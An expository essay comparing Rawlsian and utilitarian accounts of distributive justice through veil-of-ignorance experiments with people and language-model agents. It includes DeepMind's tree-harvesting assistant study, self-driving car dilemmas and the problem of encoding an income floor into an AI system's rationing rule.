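Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe Harsanyi as assuming that people are risk-neutral, and they represented his rule as maximizing average income. But Harsanyi has people behind the veil maximize expected utility. If those people are risk-averse, average utility can rise while average income falls.

Suppose half the people in a society have incomes of $5,000 and the other half have incomes of $45,000. Guaranteeing everyone $12,000 would reduce the higher income to $30,000. The last column measures utility as the logarithm of income in thousands of dollars.

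| | Lower income | Higher income | Average income | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | $5,000 | $45,000 | $25,000 | 2.71 |
| Minimum of $12,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | $21,000 | 2.94 |

The minimum lowers average income by $4,000 but raises average utility. With the usual formula for relative risk aversion, Harsanyi's theory would lead anyone with a coefficient above about 0.5 to vote for the minimum.

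The same reasoning shows how far a utilitarian would redistribute. Let x be the poorer person's income and y the richer person's, and suppose each dollar the poorer person gains costs the richer one k dollars. A small transfer raises their average utility if

u′(x) > k × u′(y),

where u′ is the value of an extra dollar. With relative risk aversion of r, this becomes

(y/x)^r > k.

If r is 1 and each dollar the poorer person gains costs the richer person two, a utilitarian will keep transferring money until the richer person has twice as much as the poorer one.

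A group that held strictly to a $12,000 floor would refuse to let one person fall to $11,900 even if everyone else gained $10,000, but a utilitarian with moderate risk aversion would accept. An experimenter could offer groups this exchange after they had chosen a floor. If a group accepted, its floor was probably a rough way of getting insurance. If it refused, it would be harder to describe as utilitarian.

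Hare's comparison with fire insurance helps distinguish prudence from maximin. Suppose a house worth $200,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down. A policy that covers $180,000 of the loss costs $300, and covering the last $20,000 costs another $10,000. Maximin requires the owner to buy the extra cover, because she will be $10,000 better off if the house burns. Most cautious people would buy only the basic policy. So would most people who maximize expected utility, so Hare's point counts against maximin but not against Harsanyi.

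*Rawlsian Justice as the Core of a Game* (Roemer and Howe, 1980), an early version of Howe and Roemer's 1981 article, treats a social contract as the core of a game, meaning the agreements that no subgroup could improve on for its own members by breaking away. The model predicts that moderately risk-averse people will settle on a core agreement that sets a floor, so this kind of caution could lead a whole society to adopt one without any moral commitment to helping the poor.

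Frohlich and Oppenheimer rejected caution as the explanation for the floor constraint's popularity, but they relied on a crude measure of risk attitudes. Later experiments suggest that caution accounts for most of the average preference for equality behind a veil. So Howe and Roemer, who correctly predicted that people would choose a floor constraint, may also have been right that caution is the reason. If so, its popularity does not count against Harsanyi.

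If subjects vote for an income floor because of ordinary risk aversion, that might still be a problem for anyone who thinks the vote has moral weight. Rawls objects that if we measure utility by people's choices among gambles, their attitudes to risk will affect what counts as their welfare, and he considers those attitudes morally arbitrary. In his view, showing that a floor follows from ordinary risk aversion would not show that it is just.

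Other experiments are more troublesome for Harsanyi than the votes for a floor. Many people violate the axioms of expected utility, value fair chances as Diamond did, or treat earned money differently from money won by luck. Harsanyi could call these choices mistakes, since his theory is about what rational and impartial people would choose. But the more choices he dismisses, the less he can rely on people's actual choices behind a veil to support his theory.

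### Whether agreement is evidence about justice

Gaertner and Schokkaert describe a traditional division, associated with David Hume, between what people believe is just and what is just. Majority support doesn't make a view right, so we can't conclude anything about justice from the fact that 78 percent of groups chose an income floor unless we add a moral premise. Frohlich and Oppenheimer supply one, so they don't infer "ought" from "is" alone. But their premise is about ideally impartial people, while their evidence comes from students who knew almost everything about themselves except which income they would draw.

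Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest a more modest use for such evidence. Rawls asks us to adjust our principles and considered judgments until they fit together, a state he calls reflective equilibrium. Schokkaert and Tarroux worry that a theorist's own judgments may be biased, particularly if the theorist is a white, highly educated male professor with an income in the top tenth. Following a 1992 paper by the philosopher David Miller, they propose including other people's judgments. The majority could still be wrong, but a theorist who disagreed with it would need to explain why.

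This is a good reason to take the experiments seriously. Someone who finds maximin obviously fair should be troubled that so few of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students ranked it first, and that even fewer did so after discussing it. Here the students count as people with opinions about justice, not as imitations of Rawls's parties, so the thinness of their veil matters less than whether their opinions were well informed and carefully considered.

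One reason for doubt is that people may favour the rules they grew up with. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that institutions strongly influence attitudes to redistribution, and that cultural differences persist after people move to another country. Frohlich and Oppenheimer point out that income support in Western democracies seems to follow the floor constraint. They take this as a sign that their result is politically practical, but the students may have chosen a floor because it was familiar. The votes for a floor in communist Warsaw are some evidence against this explanation.

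People's judgments also depend on their factual beliefs. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a study by Andreas Kuhn in which eastern Germans wanted more redistribution than western Germans. The two groups considered about the same amount of wage inequality fair, but the eastern Germans thought existing wages were more unequal. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students similarly argued about whether a high floor would stop people from working. If some of them were wrong about incentives, their votes are a poor guide to what they would think fair if they knew the facts.

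Popular judgments could also support part of Harsanyi's case, his objection that maximin would discriminate against the legitimate needs of people who are relatively wealthy, healthy or talented. By 2003, just over half of Gaertner's students in Osnabrück put a disabled person's needs ahead of one child's education but not ahead of several children's, so they gave the worst off some priority, but not absolute priority.

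A theorist who includes popular opinion in reflective equilibrium must also include the judgments that fit neither theory. In the spectator experiments, many people wanted to reward the better worker. Rawls denies that shares should match moral worth, and a utilitarian values rewards only for their effects on welfare. Popular views about merit could therefore be a bigger problem for both theories than views about the minimum are for either one.

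### Which predictions failed

The experiments refute two predictions about ordinary people who know that a fair draw will assign their incomes: that they will agree on maximin, and that they will usually choose to maximize average income. Of 81 groups, only one chose maximin and ten chose to maximize average income. Neither result refutes a claim about what Rawls's or Harsanyi's idealized people would choose, but both make it harder to defend such a claim by asking readers to imagine themselves behind a veil.

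A defender of Rawls has to say which difference between the students and the parties in Rawls's original position would change the choice, and experimenters can test some of those differences separately. Hiding the odds made no difference in Andersson and Lyttkens's study of life years, while making a low share more damaging changed many choices in Taiwan. So far, these results support Rawls's point about intolerable losses more than his point about unknown probabilities. But people who maximize expected utility also want protection from intolerable losses, so the results do not favour Rawls over Harsanyi.

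## Which rule do people choose for an AI system from behind a veil?

In a series of British experiments, most people behind a veil told an AI assistant to help the worst-off members of their group, although it would have produced more in total by helping the best-off. But when people consider from behind a veil whom a self-driving car should save, they become more likely to favour saving the greater number. Most of the difference comes from how the experimenters set up the choices, although the first result looks like support for Rawls and the second like support for Harsanyi.

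### Four fields and one assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse, and expected a bonus for every tree. An AI assistant would add to some of the harvests, following one of two rules. It would either "collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the dense fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players, which meant working in the sparse ones.

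The researchers told each participant that they had been randomly picked to choose the assistant's rule, and that the other players would never find out who had chosen it. The computer assigned the fields at random. Some participants chose the rule before learning their field, and the rest chose afterwards. In every study except the fourth, participants believed the other three players were people, but they were computer programs. Everyone received the full £1.50 bonus regardless of the rule they chose, but participants didn't know this when choosing.

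The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. The table excludes people who failed a comprehension test.

| Study | What was different | People | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) | 0.003 |
| 2 | Larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) | 0.002 |
| 3 | Players harvested trees in a live video game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) | 0.036 |
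| 4 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 213 | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) | 0.049 |
| 5 | Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | no clear effect | 0.21 |

If 75 percent of people behind the veil choose a rule, the odds are 3 to 1. An odds ratio of 2.6 would then mean that about 54 percent choose it without the veil, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean about 24 percent. These figures are only illustrations, because the statistical model also adjusted for the field each informed participant had.

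*How can we build human values into AI?* (2023), by Gabriel and McKee, two of the researchers, includes a chart showing that almost three quarters of participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. They describe the share among informed participants as almost a quarter, but also as about half the share behind the veil, which would be higher. If the chart shows study 1, the odds ratio fits the figure of almost a quarter. The veil made less difference in the larger studies.

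The evidence from the fifth version is inconclusive, although Gabriel and McKee write that the pattern appeared in all five. Participants in that study saw the same bar charts of who would get what, without any description of the rules. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words to start thinking morally about the choice. The words may also have pushed participants towards one answer, since calling players "most disadvantaged" gives a reason to help those players. The study was too small to show whether the descriptions mattered, because it could easily have missed an effect as large as those in studies 2 and 3.

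### Fairness or caution

After the game, participants answered a questionnaire about risk and politics. Among people behind the veil in study 1, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent of the variation in choices, and two measures of political orientation accounted for 2.5 and 1.0 percent. Whether they mentioned fairness, equality or something similar when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2 percent. In every study except the fourth, participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than informed participants did. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that concern for fairness influences choices behind the veil more than fear of risk does.

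Politics seems to have mattered little, as in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments. The comparison between fairness and risk is much less convincing. Participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. A general question about risk is not tied to the choice in this way. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field would be theirs, "I might as well make it more fair for everyone." That counts as a mention of fairness, but it could also express a wish to protect oneself from a bad outcome.

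Study 4 is a better test, because it resembles Hörisch's comparison between choosing behind a veil and choosing alone. Participants knew that no other person would gain or lose. They were equally likely to get any field, so helping the dense fields would have given them the higher expected bonus. The veil still made them more likely to choose help for the sparse fields, and the effect was not clearly smaller than in study 1. The obvious explanation is caution, but mentions of fairness still accounted for 29.8 percent of the variation, compared with 8.9 percent for attitudes to risk, so some people may also have treated the programs as if they deserved fairness.

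The studies also do not show that people want a special rule for AI, because no version of the experiment replaced the assistant with a charity or a tax office. That change would not have affected anyone's payoff. Participants may have applied their usual views about sharing to the AI assistant.

### Whether people kept their choice

After the harvest, the researchers assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which rule they would choose for another, hypothetical round. The informative answers come from people whose first choice had benefited them but would no longer do so. In study 2, these percentages of them repeated it:

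| First choice | Made behind the veil | Made knowing their field |
|---|---|---|
| Help the disadvantaged | 66% | 30% |
| Collect the most trees | 29% | 33% |

Choosing behind the veil was associated with greater commitment to the choice only among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged. Those who had chosen to maximize the harvest mostly abandoned that rule once they imagined themselves in a sparse field. Studies 1 and 3 also found that people who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice, while studies 4 and 5 found no clear difference.

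Part of the gap between 66 and 30 percent could arise even if the veil changed nobody's mind. Suppose 30 percent of people would always help the disadvantaged, and everyone else follows their own interest. Without a veil, everyone in a sparse field chooses to help the disadvantaged, and 30 percent of them keep that choice after moving to a dense field. If 75 percent choose the same rule behind the veil, including the committed 30 percent, then 40 percent of those who chose it (30 out of 75) keep it. The actual figure was well above 40 percent, which suggests that choosing behind the veil had some effect. But people lost nothing by keeping their choice in a hypothetical round, and some may have wanted to look consistent.

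### A menu with no floor

The two rules in these studies correspond roughly to maximin and average maximization. Participants could not choose a floor constraint, the most popular of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's four rules. To see why this matters, suppose the four fields yield 4, 8, 20 and 24 trees, and the assistant has 12 hours and can collect one tree per hour in a sparse field or 2.5 in a dense one.

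| Assistant's rule | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share its time between the two sparse fields | 10 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 17 |
| Guarantee everyone 8, then collect the most | 8 | 8 | 30 | 34 | 20 |
| Collect the most | 4 | 8 | 35 | 39 | 21.5 |

Someone who preferred the middle row but could choose only the first or the last would probably choose the first, because the last leaves one player with 4 trees. Someone who votes for the disadvantaged may therefore have preferred a floor constraint if it had been an option.

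Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students might have voted much the same way on this shorter menu. Based on their rankings at the start of the sessions, 67 to 80 percent would have chosen to help the disadvantaged, depending on how supporters of the range constraint voted. This assumes that supporters of a floor constraint wanted a floor high enough to rule out simple maximization. The share in DeepMind's chart, almost three quarters, is midway between those figures, so it does not show that people are more Rawlsian about AI than about income.

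Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing rules that combine maximization with a guaranteed return for the worst-off, and rules that give everyone equal help. They told Nautilus that their work was only a proof of concept (*Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?*, 2023). They also told Dolan that the results might differ for other uses of AI and in other cultures (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*, 2023). As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a version with a guaranteed return or a replication outside Britain. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) uses Frohlich and Oppenheimer's design with AI agents in place of the students.

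### Lives instead of trees

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used the veil as a preparatory exercise. Participants first considered what they would want a decision-maker to do if they could turn out to be any of the people affected. They then judged the same dilemma without the veil. After this exercise, people were more likely to favour the greater good in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation.

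In the donation decision, participants chose whether to give $200 to a charity that would cure one American of blindness or to one that would help people in India. Marketplace (2020) reports that some participants first imagined having a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being an Indian who benefited. These participants were more likely to give the money to the Indian charity. Huang and colleagues also tested whether anchoring on the first answer, thinking about probabilities or taking another person's perspective in general could explain the effects, and concluded that none of them could.

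The car dilemma involved one passenger and nine pedestrians. Behind the veil, a participant had a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, so her chance of surviving was 90 percent if the car saved the pedestrians and 10 percent if it saved the passenger. If p is her chance of surviving, her expected utility is

p × u(live) + (1 − p) × u(die).

This rises with p whatever values she assigns to living and dying, as long as she prefers to live. Caution makes no difference here, though it favours help for the sparse fields in the harvesting game. Maximin doesn't help her decide either, because the worst outcome is death under both policies. A preference for saving the nine therefore fits Harsanyi's theory without counting against Rawls's.

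*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) describes an objection from Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) that the odds in the car dilemma were uneven, so a selfish participant would favour the pedestrians because she would probably be one of them. That is true, but Harsanyi's veil is supposed to work this way. The participant was equally likely to be any of the ten people, so the nine pedestrians together counted nine times as much as the passenger. An even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian would have given the passenger's life as much weight as the nine pedestrians' lives combined.

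*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) reports a later study on who should get a scarce ventilator during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants who considered not knowing whether they were young or old became more willing to save younger patients. Older participants, who had opposed this policy, came to support it. But both theories could recommend the policy. Saving a younger patient usually adds more years of life to the total, and the younger patient is also the worse off of the two because she has lived fewer years.

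The harvesting game and the car dilemma also differ in what happens to the people the machine doesn't favour. The assistant leaves the other players with their own harvests, but the car kills someone whichever policy it follows. The trees can also be shared out in many ways, which isn't possible when the outcome is whether someone lives or dies.

Repetition would matter too. Real assistants help people many times, whereas participants in the harvesting game chose a rule for one round. In the invented example, a player in a dense field gets 15 more trees if the assistant collects as many trees as possible than if it shares its time between the sparse fields, while a player in a sparse field gets 6 fewer. Over one round, half the players gain from collecting the most trees. If the fields were drawn afresh for each of 20 rounds, a player would gain overall if she had a dense field at least six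 times, as about 98 percent of players would. If everyone kept the same field for all 20 rounds, half would lose every time. A self-interested person behind a veil therefore has much more reason to want help for the disadvantaged when disadvantage lasts.

### Italians and a third kind of car

Bruno and colleagues gave Italian participants a car dilemma with a maximin option. A car about to hit some of three pedestrians could make one of three manoeuvres. The table shows each person's chance of survival and the average chance for someone equally likely to be any of the four.

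| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| Save the most people | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74.5% |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% |

Participants chose behind two veils. One hid which chances belonged to the passenger and which to the pedestrians. The other showed the roles but hid which one the participant would have. The first study had 239 participants, who saw the dilemmas in a fixed order, and the second had 76, who saw them in varying orders.

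| Manoeuvre chosen | Study 1, roles hidden | Study 1, roles shown | Study 2, roles hidden | Study 2, roles shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 4% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Save the most people | 64% | 52% | 46% | 38% |
| Maximin | 33% | 42% | 51% | 57% |

The researchers had expected the thicker veil to make maximin more popular, as Rawls might have predicted. In the first study the thicker veil made maximin less popular, and in the second the difference between the veils was not statistically significant. Neither veil was much like Rawls's, since participants always saw the probabilities.

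The popularity of maximin is more surprising than the effect of the veils. Bruno and colleagues describe its expected value as just below that of saving the most people. But its average chance of survival is 22.5 percentage points lower, and barely better than that of protecting the passenger. A cautious person who cared only about her own life would never accept this. The instructions could also be read as giving each participant an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. Protecting the passenger would then give the best chance of survival, about 66 percent, but hardly anyone chose it. On either reading, many participants gave up some of their own imagined safety. They may have wanted to spread the risk more fairly, the kind of concern Diamond described. They may also have been unwilling to choose a manoeuvre that left someone with a 1 percent chance of survival, or found the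 numbers confusing. The choices were also hypothetical.

Once participants learned their roles, their support for saving the most people depended heavily on which role they had. In the first study, 72 percent of those who imagined being a pedestrian saved by this manoeuvre chose it, compared with 28 percent of those who imagined being the passenger. The largest group of passengers, 44 percent, chose maximin rather than protecting themselves regardless of the harm to others.

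### A rule trained on votes

Choosing from a menu limits people to rules an experimenter has already thought of. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had an AI system search for a rule that people would vote for. Groups of four people from Britain and the United States played an investment game over ten rounds. One player received 10 coins each round, and the other three each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Each player privately decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a redistribution rule divided it among the four.

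The researchers compared the AI system's rule with three others. Suppose the players start with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and contribute 5, 4, 2 and 1. The fund grows from 12 to 19.2 coins, and the three rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Gave 5 of 10 | Gave 4 of 4 | Gave 2 of 4 | Gave 1 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| In proportion to coins given ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
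| In proportion to the share of one's coins given ("liberal egalitarian") | 4.3 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

Under equal shares, players can benefit from other people's contributions without contributing themselves, and contributions fell over time. Paying in proportion to the coins given removes that problem but favours the rich player, who has more to give. *Deep mechanism design*, a later paper in this line of research, explains that the poorer majority therefore tends to dislike the proportional rule, while more egalitarian rules discourage the rich player from contributing.

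Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how earlier participants had played. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, to find a rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. They tested the rule with new groups of people, used the resulting data to improve the simulated players, and trained the rule again.

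The resulting rule mostly paid people according to the share of their coins they contributed, so it compensated for an unequal start. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of their coins, such as the player in the example who gave 1 of 4.

To test it, the researchers had each group play ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, then vote on which to use for more paid rounds.

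| Rival | Votes for the AI system's rule | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% | 776 |
| In proportion to coins given | 60.8% | 740 |
| In proportion to the share of one's coins given | 54.5% | 1,744 |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximized their returns | 57.2% | 736 |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 62.4% | 244 |

The AI system's rule no longer beat the liberal egalitarian rule when the players' starting coins were most unequal (10, 2, 2 and 2). Its narrow win elsewhere became 47.4 percent of the vote. The rule trained on simulated self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. It still lost, because the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone to share.

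These votes are good evidence about which rule people like to live under, but not about what they would choose impartially, because players knew how many coins they would receive and kept that position throughout. The simulated voters were built to favour whichever rule had paid them more relative to their starting coins, since that had best predicted real votes. An extra coin therefore counted five times as much for a player who started with 2 coins as for one who started with 10. Training thus gave more weight to poorer players' gains, which probably helps explain why the rule favoured them.

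The rule also conflicts with the floor constraint that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred, because someone who contributes little can count only on the coins she kept. But in this game a small contribution was always a choice, and many of the students in those groups also wanted to separate people who couldn't work from people who wouldn't. Experimenters could test whether impartial people would accept the rule by letting players try both the rich and the poor positions and then vote before a draw assigned their positions for the final rounds. Adding a player who couldn't contribute would show whether they still wanted a guaranteed minimum.

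## Do AI systems choose as people do, and can a laboratory preference become a machine's rule?

When groups of AI agents go through Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, most choose a floor constraint, as most of the students did. In other tests of fairness, AI systems differ a good deal from people, and their answers change with the model, the language and the form of the question. Even if people clearly share a preference for a floor, a machine can't follow it as a rule until someone decides how high the floor is, what it measures and whom it protects.

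### Thirty-three groups of agents

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, published in March 2026, Luca Deck and colleagues replaced the students with agents, which were language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) told to behave like college students. The agents ranked the four rules, made practice choices and then took turns speaking for up to ten rounds. They voted on the group's rule by secret ballot. Their pay went into an imaginary bank balance, and they took no comprehension test.

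The main comparison used three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. The researchers then tested three Chinese models and three other American ones, and separately varied the language of the agents' instructions.

| Groups | Floor constraint | Maximize the floor | Maximize the average | Range constraint | No agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
| Gemini | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
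| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| Other US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 33 |
| English instructions | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Mandarin instructions | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| Spanish instructions | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 34 |

Deck and colleagues conclude that the AI groups favoured the same rule as the students but were more uniform. Part of that difference comes from the human groups they used, whose counts match the basic version of the original experiment. All seven deadlocks in that version occurred in Warsaw after the experimenters cut the discussion short. Among groups that reached a decision, 23 of 27 student groups (85 percent) and 29 of 30 Gemini groups (97 percent) chose a floor constraint. Even with the deadlocks included, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 13 tries. The individual rankings are better evidence of uniformity, because the agents'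 rankings moved closer to their group's choice than the students' did.

The choice of model mattered more. Groups using Chinese models maximized the floor 14 times, while groups using American models did so four times, none of them with Gemini. If the two sets of models had the same tendencies, a difference this large would turn up about once in 85 tries. But each set had only three models, so one unusual model could account for much of the difference, and this isn't good evidence that Chinese and American AI differ in general.

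Changing the language mainly affected whether groups agreed. Of the 34 groups with Spanish instructions, 15 failed to choose a rule, but 17 of the other 19 chose a floor constraint. The Spanish-language agents started with more varied preferences and kept more of that variety during discussion. Few people would expect a student's view of justice to depend this much on the language of the booklet, though Frohlich and Oppenheimer never tested this.

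As with the students, we can learn little from the name of the rule about how much these groups would have redistributed, because the amount depends on how high the floor is.

### Why agreement among models adds little

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, explores the idea that a language model might be a better judge behind the veil than a person. A student behind a veil still has a social class, a sex and a life story, while a language model has none of these but is trained on text that describes people of every kind. Neuman suggests that its judgments might therefore offer a "view from everywhere".

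Neuman also gives four explanations for answers that look impartial. The model might be ignoring irrelevant facts about identity, averaging the opinions in its training text, or repeating the views of the educated, English-speaking institutions that produce much of that text. Or its developers might have rewarded it for sounding fair and inclusive. Only the first would resemble the reasoning Rawls had in mind, but a vote for a floor constraint is compatible with all four.

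Another problem with the replication is that the models' training text probably includes descriptions of the design and result of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's well-known study. An agent that has learned that most groups choose a floor constraint can vote for one without weighing the alternatives, and its vote then only repeats the original finding.

Running more agents doesn't help much, because their answers share a source. If n answers all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as

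n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred agents are worth about two independent respondents, and a thousand agents are still worth about two. Those two respondents would also be informative about the models, not about the people whose agreement is supposed to matter.

Some of Neuman's explanations can be tested. A researcher could describe only the incomes, health and opportunities of groups with invented names, then give the same facts about groups with familiar names. If the model's decision changed, it would be responding to the names. Comparing a model before and after its developers train it on human feedback would show how much of its apparent impartiality comes from that training. A model can also offer a good argument that the people deciding haven't thought of, and they can judge that argument without counting the model's choice as a vote.

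### Dividing goods instead of naming a rule

Differences between models and people are easier to see when both have to work out a division themselves. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) used ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. In each problem, a few people value several goods differently, and the respondent must find the fairest allocation. Four models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each answered every problem 100 times. There was no veil, and in most problems the respondent was an outside judge, like the impartial spectators in experiments with people.

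One problem has three goods and five units of money. The table shows what each good is worth to each person.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose person 1 gets good 1, person 2 gets good 2 and person 3 gets good 3. Giving the five units of money to person 2 leaves everyone with exactly 45, which is also the maximin division. But person 3 envies person 1, because good 1 is worth 50 to her. Giving her the money instead removes her envy and leaves the three with 45, 40 and 50.

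| Division | People | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | 55.1% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| 45, 40, 50 | 12.7% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Across the ten problems, people often chose equal payoffs, while the models rarely did unless the equal division had some other advantage. The models more often produced divisions with no envy, or divisions in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. They favoured maximin mainly when it also avoided envy.

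When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of four or five divisions, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60 percent of the time in every problem, and Claude chose it more than 70 percent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never did. Judging by their explanations, the models without a menu often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which seldom produces equal payoffs, and they made mistakes in arithmetic. GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have missed the equal division because they failed to find it, not because they disliked equality.

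More recent models still differ from people. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions that 150 people had answered. Each respondent played one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. In one question, the whole treasure was worth $236 to the respondent and her own share was worth $73, somewhat more than a quarter, and she had to say whether this was acceptable. In other versions, she had to say whether she wanted to swap shares with another pirate.

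The models gave the same answer as the matching person 55 to 67 percent of the time. Larger models were no closer to people. Phi-4, a small model, agreed with people most often, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest one tested, did so 61 percent of the time. People disagree with one another, so no model could have scored 100 percent, but the models' errors had a pattern. When respondents could see how the rest of the treasure had been divided, people accepted 86 percent of shares worth around a quarter of it or somewhat less, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19 percent. It seems to have rejected shares whenever another pirate had something it valued more.

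The models were also more uniform in how they traded. They took more than 80 percent of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half. Many people sometimes gave up value so that another pirate could gain, which most models never did. *General Social Agents* (2025) found similar uniformity in simple choices between two ways of splitting money. In most of these choices, people divided fairly evenly between the options, while an AI system without special instructions picked the same side nearly every time.

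Agents that match the typical human answer in one round may still behave differently from people later. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that groups of agents resembled groups of people at the start of an interaction but not as it developed. People usually contribute less to a shared fund over time, but ten of the eleven models did not reproduce this decline. This is a reason to be cautious about using agents to predict how people would live under a distributive rule, even if the agents vote for the same rule as people do.

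### Four plans for a power shortage

Even if most people want a guaranteed minimum and then the highest average, as the human experiments suggest, an engineer would need more information to build that preference into a machine. For example, an AI system might ration electricity among four districts with equal populations. District D is remote, and much of the power sent there is lost on the way. The table shows hours of electricity per day under each available plan.

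| Plan | District A | District B | District C | District D | Average | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 22 | 16 | 2 | 16 | Average maximization |
| 2 | 22 | 18 | 14 | 6 | 15 | Floor of 6 hours |
| 3 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 13 | Floor of 8 hours |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | Maximin |

Two engineers could both install "the rule people choose" and leave district D with different amounts of power. The vote for a floor constraint rules out plan 1 only if the floor is above 2 hours, and it doesn't help the engineers choose between plans 2 and 3. If they set the floor at 10 hours, no plan meets it, and the machine needs another instruction. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's procedure would have selected plan 4 in that case, but a designer could instead lower the floor until some plan qualified or call in a human.

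The floor also needs a unit and a time period. A machine could meet a floor of "8 hours a day", averaged over a week, by supplying power for 14 hours on four days and none on the other three. That might suit someone who needs power to do laundry, but not someone who keeps insulin in a refrigerator.

Next, the engineer has to decide whom the rule protects. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, proposes guidelines for AI derived from Rawls, including one that inequalities affected by AI must benefit the least advantaged most. She notes that identifying the least advantaged is already very difficult. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) turns maximin into a formal test, which a decision rule passes if no other possible rule gives the worst-off group a higher expected utility. To apply the test, the engineer must choose a measure of utility and decide which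 people have equal claims to it.

Using groups instead of individuals can change which plan a machine selects. Suppose the 9 hours for district D in plan 4 are an average of 14 hours in one half of the district and 4 in the other, while under plan 3 both halves get 8. A machine that compares districts will still select plan 4, but one that compares neighbourhoods will select plan 3, because plan 4 leaves half the district with only 4 hours.

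Average maximization has the same problem. Suppose the machine counts registered customers, and each district has the same number, but many people in district D share unregistered connections. If 70 percent of residents live in district D and 10 percent in each of the others, the average resident gets 7.6 hours under plan 1 and 10 under plan 3. Even someone who cared only about the average would choose plan 3 if everyone were counted.

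People's choices about money may not apply to electricity, let alone to health. If a medical device needs 9 hours a day to recharge, 8 hours of power may be no better for its owner than 2. The student experiment in Taiwan showed that a threshold like this can make the equal split much more popular, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents treated a need for vitamins very differently from a taste for fruit. An engineer who took a floor from an income experiment would have no reason to expect the same people to endorse it for electricity.

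The available options also matter. If residents could vote only for plan 1 or plan 4, supporters of either floor would have to vote for plan 4, so the vote wouldn't show which floor they favored. The British study of an AI assistant that harvested trees had the same problem.

### One draw and a million decisions

A laboratory group usually draws its incomes once, but a machine may apply the same rule to millions of people, so even a small risk of falling below the income floor can affect many of them. If a rule keeps each person above the floor with a probability of 99.9 percent, the chance that nobody in a group of five falls below it is about 99.5 percent, assuming their risks are independent. Among a million people, about a thousand will fall below it. The students never had to decide whether the floor should be guaranteed to everyone or only very likely for each person.

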